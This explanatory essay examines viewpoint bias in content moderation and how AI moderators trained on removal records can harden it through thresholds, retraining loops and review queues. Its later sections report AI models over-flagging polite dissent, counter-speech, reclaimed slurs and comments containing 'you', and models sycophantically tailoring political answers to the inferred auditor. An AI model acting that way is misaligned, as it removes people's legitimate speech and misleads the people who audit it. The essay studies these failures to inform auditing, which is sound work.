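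The group kept an unusually good record of its moderation. Members could flag posts they thought broke the rules. If a moderator agreed, they normally crossed out the passage but left it legible, and added a reason. The researchers could therefore read nearly everything moderators objected to among 350,376 posts written between 2007 and 2017.

The researchers also needed to identify members with unpopular views. Readers could tag any post "agree" or "disagree", so the researchers counted a member as holding the minority view in a thread if the member's posts there drew more disagreement than agreement. Members who held the minority view in most of their threads counted as minority-view users. As a check, two people judged whether 40 posts were liberal or conservative, and their answers matched the tags very closely.

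To account for members' conduct, Shen and colleagues used software that sorted sentences by what they do in a conversation, such as making a claim or reporting a personal experience. Three kinds of sentence were especially common in posts that moderators had acted on, so the researchers treated them as risky. These were personal views, including harsh judgements of other members, short exclamations like "le sigh", and sentences that questioned or evaluated what somebody else had said.

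At the same level of risky conduct, the odds that moderators would act on a post were 5.7 times as high if its writer held minority views. Yet the researchers called the effect small and its impact negligible because Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the difference between two groups, was only 0.13. They concluded that members often exaggerated the bias.

Both figures can be correct because moderators acted on very few posts. If they crossed out something in 2 of every 1,000 posts by majority-view members, odds 5.7 times as high would mean about 11 in every 1,000 for the minority. Moderators would still leave nearly 99 percent of the minority's posts alone, so knowing a member's viewpoint would do little to help predict whether they would act on any single post. Calling the effect of viewpoint "negligible" still seems too strong, because moderators could suspend or ban members who repeatedly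 broke the rules, and a conservative who posted every day would accumulate offences several times as fast as an equally abrasive liberal.

The conservatives complained of uneven enforcement rather than outright censorship. Most members whose posts had been crossed out accepted that they had broken a rule, but they objected that others got away with the same thing. This could happen even if every moderator were impartial, because moderators judged the posts that members flagged, and fewer readers had a reason to flag a liberal who was rude to a conservative than the reverse. A model trained on that record would learn to allow rude posts from the majority as well as to penalize them from the minority.

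Complaints alone are weak evidence of bias. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), a survey experiment, found that participants' ratings of a moderation process depended more on whether they agreed with its decisions than on any other variable measured. Agreement could shift a rating by about 7.4 points out of 20. People who regularly disagree with moderators' decisions are therefore likely to see even fair moderators as unfair.

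### Telling opinion from conduct and topic

A difference in removal rates doesn't by itself show that moderators are biased against a viewpoint. Suppose that moderators of the cycling subreddit remove 100 of 1,000 comments against compulsory helmets (10 percent) and 50 of 1,000 comments in favour (5 percent). Opponents may have written 200 insulting comments and supporters 100, with moderators removing half of the insulting comments on each side. Or each side may have written 100 insulting comments, with moderators removing half of those on each side plus 50 polite comments by opponents. The totals are the same in both cases, but only the second involves viewpoint bias.

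Differences in topic can produce the same gap. If opponents of helmets keep raising the subject in threads about bicycle repair, a rule against off-topic comments will mostly affect them. To find out whether opinion itself contributes to the gap, a researcher has to compare comments that match in conduct and topic but differ in opinion. *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation* formalizes such comparisons and applies them to YouTube comments.

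Matching on conduct is difficult because it requires a definition of conduct, and one taken from moderators' decisions may contain their bias. Shen and colleagues chose their risky sentences partly by looking at which ones moderators punished. These included sentences questioning somebody else's view, which members who disagree with the majority can hardly avoid writing. By treating such questioning as misconduct, the researchers may have hidden some of the bias they were trying to measure.

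Other features of the Ravelry study could have made the bias look larger. Its statistical model didn't account for a thread's subject, so conservatives who spent more time in bitter threads would seem to be moderated for their opinions. Readers may also have tagged posts "disagree" because they were obnoxious, so some members classed as holding minority views may just have been unpleasant. It isn't clear whether the study's errors overstate or understate the bias overall.

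The experiments by Ashokkumar and colleagues are stronger evidence than the field data that people penalise opinions as such, but weaker evidence of what happens in working communities. Together, the two sources make it likely that many removal records contain some viewpoint bias. They don't establish how much a given subreddit's record contains, and a developer would be unwise to apply a figure from Ravelry.

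### Whether members agree with the removals

Even a moderator with no political bias may enforce standards that members don't share. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) surveyed 798 commenters on a subreddit where members post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The researchers had approached the moderators of 20 subreddits, and only this subreddit's moderators agreed to every request, including access to private moderation data.

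For four of the five rules, more than 70 percent of members rated their support at least 4 out of 5. The exception was a ban on accusing others of arguing in bad faith, which averaged 3.5. One moderator said the team had adopted this rule because so many members did not think such accusations were inherently rude.

The researchers then showed each participant five reported comments and asked what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the real moderators had done. Members wanted fewer removals than moderators carried out for every rule except the one on deltas, the points members award to whoever changes their mind. The correlation between members' opinions and the moderators' decisions ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Members' predictions didn't match the moderators' decisions much better than their opinions did.

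The widest gap concerned a rule that direct replies to a post must challenge some part of it or ask a clarifying question. Members expected moderators to remove 39 percent of the comments reported under this rule, but moderators removed 80 percent. The rule is meant to protect argument, so it removes replies that simply agree with the post. A model trained on these removals would learn to take down replies like "I've felt this way for a while", which is what r/ChangeMyView wants but would be a disaster in a support group. Strict enforcement can serve dissent, and some members welcome it. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024), based on 1.89 million Reddit posts and comments, links strict enforcement to more favourable views of moderators in news communities than in some other kinds.

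Koshy and colleagues did not measure viewpoint bias, and the low correlations are not evidence of it. They studied only reported comments, which are more contentious than most, and a survey answer may be a gut reaction. The two members assigned to a comment gave conflicting answers 30 percent of the time, and in those cases no moderator could have satisfied both. When participants saw the rules and looked at the comments again, they found many more violations, but their judgements did not match the moderators' significantly better. But the survey may overstate agreement between members and moderators, because people who had already left over the moderation could not answer it.

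### What a removal record leaves out

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView sometimes disagree with one another too. Four of them reviewed 134 old comments for the study, with two moderators reviewing each comment. They disagreed with each other 14 percent of the time and with the original decision 26 percent of the time. A removal record usually combines the decisions of several moderators, often without naming them. On Ravelry, moderators did not sign their edits, so Shen and colleagues could not tell whether the bias came from the whole team or from one or two members.

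Suppose one moderator of the cycling subreddit removes only insults, while another removes insults and polite objections to helmets, and each handles half of the comments. Their combined record would show half of the polite objections removed. A model trained on it would estimate a 50% chance of removal for the next one, even though each moderator would be sure of what to do. If the record identified moderators, even by a code, the team could easily see that the two disagreed and discuss it before a developer trained a model.

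Reasons for removals would also help, but Alipour and colleagues found that moderators' logs seldom include them. Moderators of r/ChangeMyView usually explain removals in public. Even there, a stated reason shows only which rule the moderator cited, and a rule as loose as Big Issues Debate's "behave civilly" explains very little. Removal records may be most useful for finding cases worth rereading.

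Removal records don't include comments that people decided not to post. On Reddit, people who believe they are in the minority stay silent 72.6 percent of the time, according to *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025). Those who do speak up may care less about disapproval, and some of them will be blunter than those who stay silent. If so, opposition to helmets will look ruder in the removal record than it is among the subreddit's members, because the polite comments that would have corrected that impression were never posted.

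## How automation can harden a moderator's tendencies

A model trained on moderators' uneven removal decisions can be stricter than the moderators, even if its developer only wants to reproduce those decisions. The cause may be the decision threshold, retraining, missing evidence about removed comments, or the software's influence on human reviewers. Some of these can also make a model more lenient than the moderators.

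### Thresholds

Suppose that moderators of the cycling subreddit removed 60 of 100 similar comments against compulsory helmets. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, so moderators remove about 60 percent of the comments it gives a probability of 0.6. If a calibrated model can't distinguish the 60 removed comments from the other 40, it gives every comment of this kind a probability of 0.6. A system that removes every comment with a probability above 0.5 would then remove all of the next 100, although the moderators would have kept 40 of them.

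In the same way, a moderator's 40 percent tendency to remove a type of comment disappears under a calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5. The model scores each comment 0.4, so the system removes none. Most bias against polite dissent is probably also well below 50 percent. In the experiments by Ashokkumar and colleagues, participants removed only 6 or 7 percent of inoffensive comments overall. The same model would erase a bias of that size.

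Many models are not calibrated, however. Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal numbers of removed and kept comments. This is reasonable for research, but if a developer uses such a classifier for enforcement without correcting its probabilities, they will be too high. If moderators remove 4 percent of all comments, balancing the training data multiplies the odds of removal by 24. A kind of comment that moderators removed 10 percent of the time then gets a probability of about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would remove any kind of comment that moderators removed more often than average.

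Adding precedents to a prompt can also push comments over a fixed threshold. Mazzoni and Failla asked Laya whether posts in the HateXplain collection were offensive, and counted any probability above 0.5 as a yes. When they added five labelled examples to each prompt, Laya flagged many more posts and its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 43.3 percent. Its ability to rank offensive posts above normal ones fell almost to chance.

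The threshold effect doesn't occur if the model can detect what distinguished the 60 removed comments from the other 40. If only the removed comments contained insults, a good model might give them 0.95 and the others 0.05, and a threshold of 0.5 would reproduce the moderators' decisions. But if the difference was which moderator was on duty, the model couldn't detect it from the text and would give all 100 comments about 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 would then leave them all up.

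*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes the same problem with photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If the training data contain twice as many nurses and the pictures give no other clue, a model that always picks the most likely label will label every woman a nurse. A model that chose labels at random in the original proportions would keep the ratio at two to one. An AI moderator could likewise remove a random 60 percent of the helmet comments, but this would be hard to justify to people whose comments were removed while similar ones stayed up. Sending all the helmet comments to a review queue is more sensible if volunteers have the time.

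### Retraining on the system's own decisions

Suppose the subreddit uses the model with the threshold of 0.5, and people review 10 of the next 100 comments and remove them at their old rate. The software removes the other 90 and people remove 6, so the new record shows 96 removals. A model trained on that record predicts removal with a probability of 0.96. Further rounds leave that probability unchanged, because people still keep four of every 100 comments.

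A cautious threshold of 0.9 would have stopped the first model from removing any of these comments, but the retrained model's estimate is above 0.9, so the threshold no longer protects them. The developer may not notice the problem, because measured accuracy rises as the system departs from what people would have done. Removing all of these comments would have matched 60 percent of the moderators' original decisions, but it matches 96 percent of the new record.

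This effect depends on mixing the software's decisions with people's in the training data. If the developer trained the second model only on the ten comments that people re-decided, it would learn 0.6 again, though ten cases is a small sample. Reddit's harassment filter, for example, was trained on such a mix.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, *D(θ)* is the data that result from using a model with parameters *θ*. Retraining means finding the model that best fits *D(θ)*, deploying it, and repeating this on the resulting data. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, as it does once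 the helmet model reaches 0.96.

They proved that retraining converges to a stable model under three conditions. The loss, which measures prediction error, must be smooth. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate around a single lowest point. Finally, a small change in the model must not change the data too much. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states this last condition as *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* is the sensitivity of the data to the model, *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss, and *β* measures its smoothness. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

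A hard threshold violates the condition on sensitivity. If the model's estimate moves from 0.49 to 0.51, removals in the next record jump from 6 in 100 to 96. Retraining still settles in the helmet example, but it can settle at either of two removal rates. Had the first model underestimated the probability as 0.49, the software would have kept all 90 comments it handled, people would have removed 6 of the other 10, and the next model would have estimated 0.06. The same moderators could therefore end up with a subreddit where nearly all objections to helmets are removed or hardly any are, depending on whether the first model's estimate was 11 points too low.

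A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest prediction error on the data it brings about. They use a biased coin to show how this differs from stability. Let *μ* be the coin's original bias and *ε* the strength of the prediction's influence on the toss. The stable model predicts a bias of *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal one *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). With *μ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.2, the predictions are 0.125 and about 0.167. The optimal model makes the coin more lopsided because a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

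Tuning an AI moderator for accuracy alone is worrying because a subreddit that removes 96 percent of objections is easier to predict than one that removes 60 percent. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can have arbitrarily higher prediction error than the optimal one. Neither stability nor optimality in this sense measures the harm to members whose comments are removed.

Fresh human decisions can limit the drift. Taori and Hashimoto consider a record that grows by *m* human decisions and *k* model decisions in each round. They prove that if a model's bias never exceeds that of its training data by more than *δ*, the total increase in bias stays below *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*, however many rounds follow. If *δ* is two percentage points, the limit is 20 points when people make a tenth of the new decisions and 4 points when they make half. This result is of little use for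 the thresholded helmet model, because its first step already adds 40 points.

In their experiments, feedback left an image classifier fairly stable but increased gender bias in a system that labelled people's roles in pictures. It also made generated text more toxic and repetitive. Their proof assumes that the model doesn't affect which new items arrive. That may be reasonable for photographs, but members of a subreddit may stop posting objections or learn to phrase them differently.

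No published study appears to have followed an AI-moderated community through successive rounds of retraining and measured whether it became less tolerant of dissent. Such a loop is mathematically possible, but its frequency and size are unknown.

### Where moderators look

A feedback loop can also arise when a model makes no final decisions but determines where people look for violations. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who patrols one of two neighbourhoods each day. An urn contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other. The officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer observes a crime on that patrol, the officer adds another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

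If the two neighbourhoods' crime rates are 10 and 11 percent, the system eventually sends every patrol to the one with 11 percent. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The system never detects that the rates are equal, because it gets no information from the neighbourhood the officer didn't visit.

Ensign and colleagues found that including crimes reported by residents reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, even if residents report crime at its true rate. Their remedy is to discard a larger share of the incidents found in heavily patrolled areas. If the officer goes to one neighbourhood 90 percent of the time, the system ignores 90 percent of the crimes discovered there. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, this brought the predictions back to roughly the correct proportions.

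The urn model fits a review queue much better than it fits an AI moderator that reads every comment, which has no patrols to allocate. If software fills the queue with comments about helmets because moderators removed many of them last month, volunteers with an hour to spare will find violations there and miss those in threads about parking. Members' reports correct this less well than the reports in Ensign's model do, since members may report opponents more readily than allies. The proposed remedy could still help. A developer could give less weight to removals of the kinds of comments that the software showed moderators unusually often.

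### Missing evidence about removed comments

Ensign and colleagues point out that a hiring algorithm receives feedback only on people whom the company hired. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines whether anyone will learn that it was wrong. Members can report or complain about an abusive comment that an AI moderator leaves up, but a reasonable comment that it removes will get no replies or votes to suggest that members valued it. The system therefore gets far less evidence of being too strict than of being too lenient.

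The same gap can affect a system's tests. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that users give feedback only on items a system recommends. Adding this feedback to the training data makes those data less representative, and adding it to the test data makes the evaluation less reliable. A moderation test set that treats every unchallenged removal as correct has a similar flaw.

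The problem is less severe in moderation than in hiring. An employer can't observe how a rejected applicant would have performed, but a moderator can read a removed comment and judge whether it broke a rule. Rereading a random sample of removals would catch many errors, including ones that nobody appealed. But it wouldn't show how other members would have replied to the removed comments, or whether they would have found them persuasive.

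### Coverage and deference

Volunteer moderators read only some of what members post, while software can read all of it. Suppose that moderators read 30 of 100 objections to helmets and removed 18. If the developer trains a model only on the 30 they read, the model learns that such objections have a 0.6 probability of removal and, with a threshold of 0.5, removes all 100. If the developer counts the 70 unread comments as approved, the model learns a probability of 0.18 and removes none. Whether members can object then depends on how the developer labels unread comments, which few members would guess.

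Software that checked every post could make enforcement fairer by catching rude members of the majority who go unflagged, as some may have on Ravelry.

There is good evidence from Wikipedia that software suggestions affect human reviewers. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied the tool RCFilters on 23 language editions. A machine-learning system estimated the probability that each edit was damaging, and RCFilters put a coloured mark beside edits that scored above certain thresholds. Editors could ignore the marks. The researchers compared edits just below and just above a threshold, because the two groups should have been almost equal in quality.

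At the threshold for "maybe damaging", the share of edits that other editors reverted, or undid, rose from about 5.6 percent to about 17 percent. At "likely damaging", it rose from about 25 to 47 percent. These are very large effects for a coloured dot, but the study's design can't distinguish whether reviewers deferred to the software against their own judgement or the dot simply drew attention to bad edits that people would otherwise have missed.

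TeBlunthuis and colleagues found no increase in the share of reviewers' reverts that other editors overturned. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that a third person undid fell slightly, from 3.08 to 2.81 percent at the "likely damaging" threshold. This is somewhat reassuring, because more reverts should have been overturned if reviewers had mostly been deferring to the mark, although the third person may have seen the same mark.

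The effect on fairness was mixed. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, a mark raised the revert rate from 4.6 to 14.3 percent for registered editors and from 13.5 to 19.2 percent for unregistered editors, so the gap between them narrowed. But among registered editors, marks at that threshold affected those without a profile page, who are usually newer, much more than those with one. The study did not measure editors' opinions, so it is unclear whether similar marks would narrow or widen a gap between majority and minority views.

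The system behind RCFilters had one safeguard against learning from its own influence. Its developers trained it on edits that volunteers had labelled without seeing who made them, and on edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were good. If they had used ordinary reverts as labels, the next model could have learned that edits just above a threshold were three times as likely to be damaging as those just below it, even though the dot marking edits above the threshold had caused most of the difference.

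### Newcomers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia also provides the longest record of what happens when a community partly automates rejection. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examines why the number of active editors on the English edition fell after peaking at 56,400 in March 2007. While the edition was growing rapidly, editors had built tools to deal with vandalism. Some were bots that reverted edits on their own. Others, such as Huggle, showed a person a queue of suspicious edits to approve or reject with a single click.

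To find out whether newcomers had become worse, the researchers sampled 100 from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters who could not see the dates judged whether each newcomer's first edits were in good faith. The share acting in good faith fell from 92.2 percent in early 2005 to 79.8 percent in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent. The share of good-faith newcomers still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent and did not recover.

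Newcomers who had an edit reverted were less likely to stay, and less likely still if the revert was made with a tool. Among good-faith newcomers, the additional association with tool use was very imprecise (*p* = .047), and the estimates are compatible with a reduction in the odds of staying of anywhere from about 3 to 99 percent. In a much larger sample of all newcomers, those reverted with a tool had roughly half the odds of staying of those reverted without one, but that sample included the vandals the tools were meant to drive away.

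The timing is also evidence against the tools being the main cause. They accounted for none of the reverts of good-faith newcomers in the sample at the start of 2006 and 40 percent by 2010, but most of the fall in retention had happened by early 2007. The percentages are also based on small numbers, since the sample had about 80 good-faith newcomers in each half-year, and the number reverted rose from roughly 5 to roughly 15.

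There is stronger evidence that tools changed how editors treated newcomers. By custom, a Wikipedia editor whose edit is reverted should raise the matter on the article's discussion page. When newcomers did so, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56 percent of the time in 2010, while those who had used Huggle replied 7 percent of the time on average. A newcomer with a good argument against a norm therefore had little chance of getting an answer from a Huggle user.

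Halfaker and colleagues also found that Wikipedia's norms became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 the number of proposals had fallen to 16. Changes to existing policy pages became more likely to be reverted, especially if a newer editor had made them. Newer editors had more success with essays, which express opinions about how Wikipedia should work but are not binding. This coincided with the spread of automated tools, but Wikipedia had also introduced a formal process for approving policies in 2005.

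Other explanations for the decline include a shortage of easy articles left to write and competition from Facebook and smartphones. *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (Community Data Science Collective, 2018) describes a replication on 769 wikis hosted by Wikia, which mostly runs fan sites. The average wiki went through a similar rise and decline. As wikis aged, editors reverted newcomers more often and undid more of newer editors' changes to policy pages. These declines began at different dates, so competition from Facebook or smartphones is unlikely to be their common cause. The wikis had too few bots and editing tools to test the effect of automation, so communities can evidently become closed to newcomers without much automation.

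Wikipedia's later attempts to treat newcomers better relied on people more than on better classifiers. The Teahouse, a pilot project, gave new editors a friendly place to get help (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013). Some language editions adopted FlaggedRevs, which hides edits by new and unregistered people until a trusted volunteer approves them. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied FlaggedRevs on 17 editions in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*. They found that it kept most bad edits out of public view and had only a very small negative effect on whether newcomers returned, which is evidence that not every barrier drives newcomers away. However, it may have discouraged people without accounts.

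By contrast, *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker) found that review before publication reduced newcomers' productivity on English Wikipedia. The study looked at drafts of whole articles, which take far more work than the typical edit, so a rejection is probably more discouraging. Waiting times may also matter. For edits by people without accounts, Tran and colleagues report a median delay of two hours on German Wikipedia and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia. Most arguments on a subreddit end long before then, so holding a comment that long would have much the same effect as removing it.

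## Auditing AI moderators for viewpoint bias

An AI moderator is easier to test for viewpoint bias than a volunteer is, because an auditor can submit hundreds of comments that differ by a few words and compare the decisions. No volunteer would keep reviewing such comments for long. The auditor first has to define equal treatment, because the same system can pass under one of the two usual definitions and fail under the other.

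### Independence and separation

*Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation* applies both definitions to moderation. Independence requires a system to remove the same share of posts from each viewpoint. If *M* is the removal of a post and *V* is the viewpoint it expresses, then:

Pr(*M* | *V* = minority) = Pr(*M* | *V* = majority)

Separation requires equal removal rates among posts with the same true violation status. The system must remove the same share of rule-breaking posts from each side, and also the same share of posts that break no rule. If *J* stands for whatever justifies a removal, this equation has to hold for every value of *J*:

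Pr(*M* | *V* = minority, *J*) = Pr(*M* | *V* = majority, *J*)

In the following example, an AI moderator on the cycling subreddit fails independence and passes separation.

| | Against compulsory helmets | For compulsory helmets |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Comments that break a rule | 200 | 100 |
| Rule-breaking comments removed | 180 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Compliant comments removed | 16 of 800 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
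| All comments removed | 196 (19.6%) | 108 (10.8%) |

Opponents lose nearly twice as many comments because they break the rules twice as often. To satisfy independence, the system would have to leave up more of the opponents' insults or remove more of the supporters' polite comments.

A system can also pass the independence test, which requires equal removal rates across viewpoints, while suppressing dissent. Suppose supporters and opponents each wrote 1,000 comments, and the system removed 100 from each side. All 100 of the supporters' removed comments broke the rules. Opponents wrote only 50 rule-breaking comments, so the other 50 they lost were polite comments that broke no rule. Both sides lost 10 percent of their comments, but only opponents lost legitimate ones. The most important figure for legitimate dissent is therefore the false-removal rate for each viewpoint, which is the share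 of its compliant comments that the system removes.

Independence is much easier to check than separation, since an auditor needs only the removals and the viewpoint of each post. To check separation, someone must also establish which posts broke a rule. Moderators' past decisions can't reliably show this if those decisions are biased, as some on local subreddits appear to be.

### The partisan gap on YouTube

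A study of YouTube shows how much the choice of definition can matter. In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) collected 84,068 comments on 258 political videos in January 2018 and checked that June which had disappeared. They found that 2.35 percent of comments were gone from videos on left-leaning channels and 4.20 percent from those on right-leaning channels. By the standard of independence, moderation was biased against the right.

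But comments under the right-leaning videos contained more swear words, and the videos themselves had more dislikes, which may have led to more reports. The researchers therefore matched comments by propensity score. They used the measured features of each comment and its video to estimate the probability that the video leaned right, then compared comments from the two sides with nearly the same probability. After this matching, the estimated removal rates were 2.51 percent on the left and 2.52 percent on the right (*p* = 0.926). Comments under videos from ideologically extreme channels were still about 50 percent more likely to disappear than those under videos from moderate ones.

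The result is good evidence that the raw gap doesn't establish political bias, but much weaker evidence that YouTube treated opinions equally. The data records the political leaning of the video's channel, not of the comment, and a conservative channel attracts liberal critics as well as supporters. If critics lost more comments than supporters under videos from both conservative and liberal channels, the study could have missed it.

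Jiang and colleagues also could not tell whether YouTube's staff or software, the video's uploader, or the commenter had removed a comment. They simulated cases in which commenters had deleted up to half of the missing comments themselves, and the left–right result held. But the simulation chose those comments at random, so it does not account for uploaders who selectively delete criticism.

The list of features that could justify a removal is also debatable. It included whether fact-checkers had rated the video false, although a false video does not make the comments under it false. Right-leaning videos were more often rated false, so matching on this feature would hide part of any gap caused by stricter moderation under false videos. The list also included personal words such as "your". Accepting these as a justification could hide bias, as counting questions as risky conduct may have done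 in the Ravelry study.

### Language models with political personas

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether giving a language model a political identity in its prompt changes how it judges harmful content. The researchers started with 200,000 machine-written descriptions of people, or personas. Six open models each took a 62-question political test in the role of every persona. The test places results on two scales, from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social questions. For each model, the researchers picked 400 personas from the four extreme corners of the results, plus 200 from the far economic left and 200 from the far right. Each model then classified the same posts or memes in the role of each chosen persona.

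Adding a persona hardly changed overall accuracy for the three text models. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, scored 80.8 percent without a persona and averaged 81.3 percent with one. One small image model lost 6.5 percentage points, so the paper is not quite right to call the changes negligible for every model.

The personas changed which posts the models flagged. On a general collection of hateful and harmless posts, personas from the same political corner agreed slightly more with one another than with personas from other corners. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.836 within a corner and 0.826 across corners. For the 70-billion version, it was 0.878 within a corner and 0.840 across corners.

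The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Agreement in the smaller Llama was 0.654 within a corner and 0.562 across corners, compared with 0.583 and 0.414 in the larger one. The larger model had lower agreement even within a corner, and its agreement across corners was lower still.

In the two larger text models, a persona flagged more of the attacks on its own side and fewer of the attacks on the other side. The smaller Llama's left-wing personas flagged more of everything. The abstract reports that personas tend to defend their own perspective while "downplaying harmfulness in opposing views", which could wrongly suggest that they excuse harmful posts written by their opponents.

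| Model | Attacks on left-wingers flagged by left persona | By right persona | Attacks on right-wingers flagged by left persona | By right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.4% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.2% | 41.4% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

A prompt that tells a model to judge as members of a community would judge also gives it an identity. These results suggest that such a prompt might make a capable model stricter about insults to the community than about insults to its critics, and that a developer who checked only accuracy would miss this bias.

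These results don't prove that this happens on real forums. Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme personas, while a cycling forum's description might have hardly any political content. They also asked the models about hate speech in general, not about a community's own rules. Most importantly for dissent, all 688 political posts were already labelled hateful, so the test could show how much abuse the models missed but not how often they would wrongly flag polite comments.

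An auditor could easily check a particular system by running the same comments with and without the description of the community. The rest of the prompt should stay fixed, because wording can matter too. When Alipour and colleagues had open models predict Reddit removals under 11 versions of a prompt, the larger models were less sensitive to the wording. But a large model can still be influenced by its prompt. Of the text models in Civelli's tests, the largest was the most divided by political identity.

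A political questionnaire is a poor way to audit an AI moderator for viewpoint bias. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three political questionnaires to six leading models and varied only what the asker said about their identity. All six models leaned left by default, but they partly tailored their answers to whoever seemed to be asking. An AI moderator's prompt normally contains a set of rules and a comment, so auditors should test the moderator with those.

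### Dialect, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

An AI moderator can also silence a minority within a community, whatever opinions its members express, by mistaking the way they write for abuse. Dialect is the best-known example. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early evidence, including a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Human annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so some of the bias came from the labels.

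Newer software has the same problem. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores that averaged 1.8 times those for text in Standard American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score candidate answers while developers train a language model, were on average 4 percent less accurate at matching human preferences when the text was in African American Language. A language model may therefore pick up some of this bias before any community has given it rules.

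Reclaimed slurs are a harder case. Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group among themselves with pride or affection, while an outsider can use the same word as abuse. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs for Black people, gay people or women. Members of those groups had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the majority of these annotators ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, and only two of the systems, both with definitions added to their prompts, did better than a program that always answered "reclaimed". WildGuard, a specialised moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, although its developers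 built it to screen requests to chatbots, not forum posts.

Agreement was worst for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system scored below zero. Chance and Chang argue that current systems place a disproportionate burden on Black users. That may be true, but part of the pattern could come from the labels. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the labels were collected and reports how far the annotators agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The score was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and only 0.06 for the slur against Black people. The systems' agreement with the majority follows roughly the same order. A model can hardly match a group's judgement closely when the group's members disagree this much, and only six annotators labelled the last slur, so one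 more person could easily change the majority.

Explaining reclaimed language in the prompt helped some models and made others worse. When the researchers added a statement to the hate-speech policy for ShieldGemma, a Google model, that reclaimed language was not a violation, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A community that adds such an exemption would probably remove fewer of its own members' posts and miss more abuse. The models that gave reasons also repeated the definitions' wording whichever verdict they reached, so an auditor shouldn't take a fluent explanation as evidence that the model applied the definition.

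The general-purpose models in that test, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), whose results also date from 2024, tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. It found that they flagged too much counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech, often while repeating some of its language. In a community where racist jokes are normal, the software may remove the comment of a dissenter who quotes one to object to it.

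Their figures also show why a community can't rely on a supplier's error rate. Google's Perspective API, long the standard tool for measuring toxicity, wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of non-hateful posts in one collection of news comments but 42.3 percent in a collection of short social-media posts. Google is shutting Perspective down at the end of 2026, after which much of the older audit literature will describe a discontinued service.

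### Replies that address someone

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments and found an error that could affect anyone who disagrees with another person. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled as toxic 12 percent of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" or similar word, and 51 percent of those that contained four or more. The rates for a single human rater were 6 and 10 percent. Haiku judged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" to be toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

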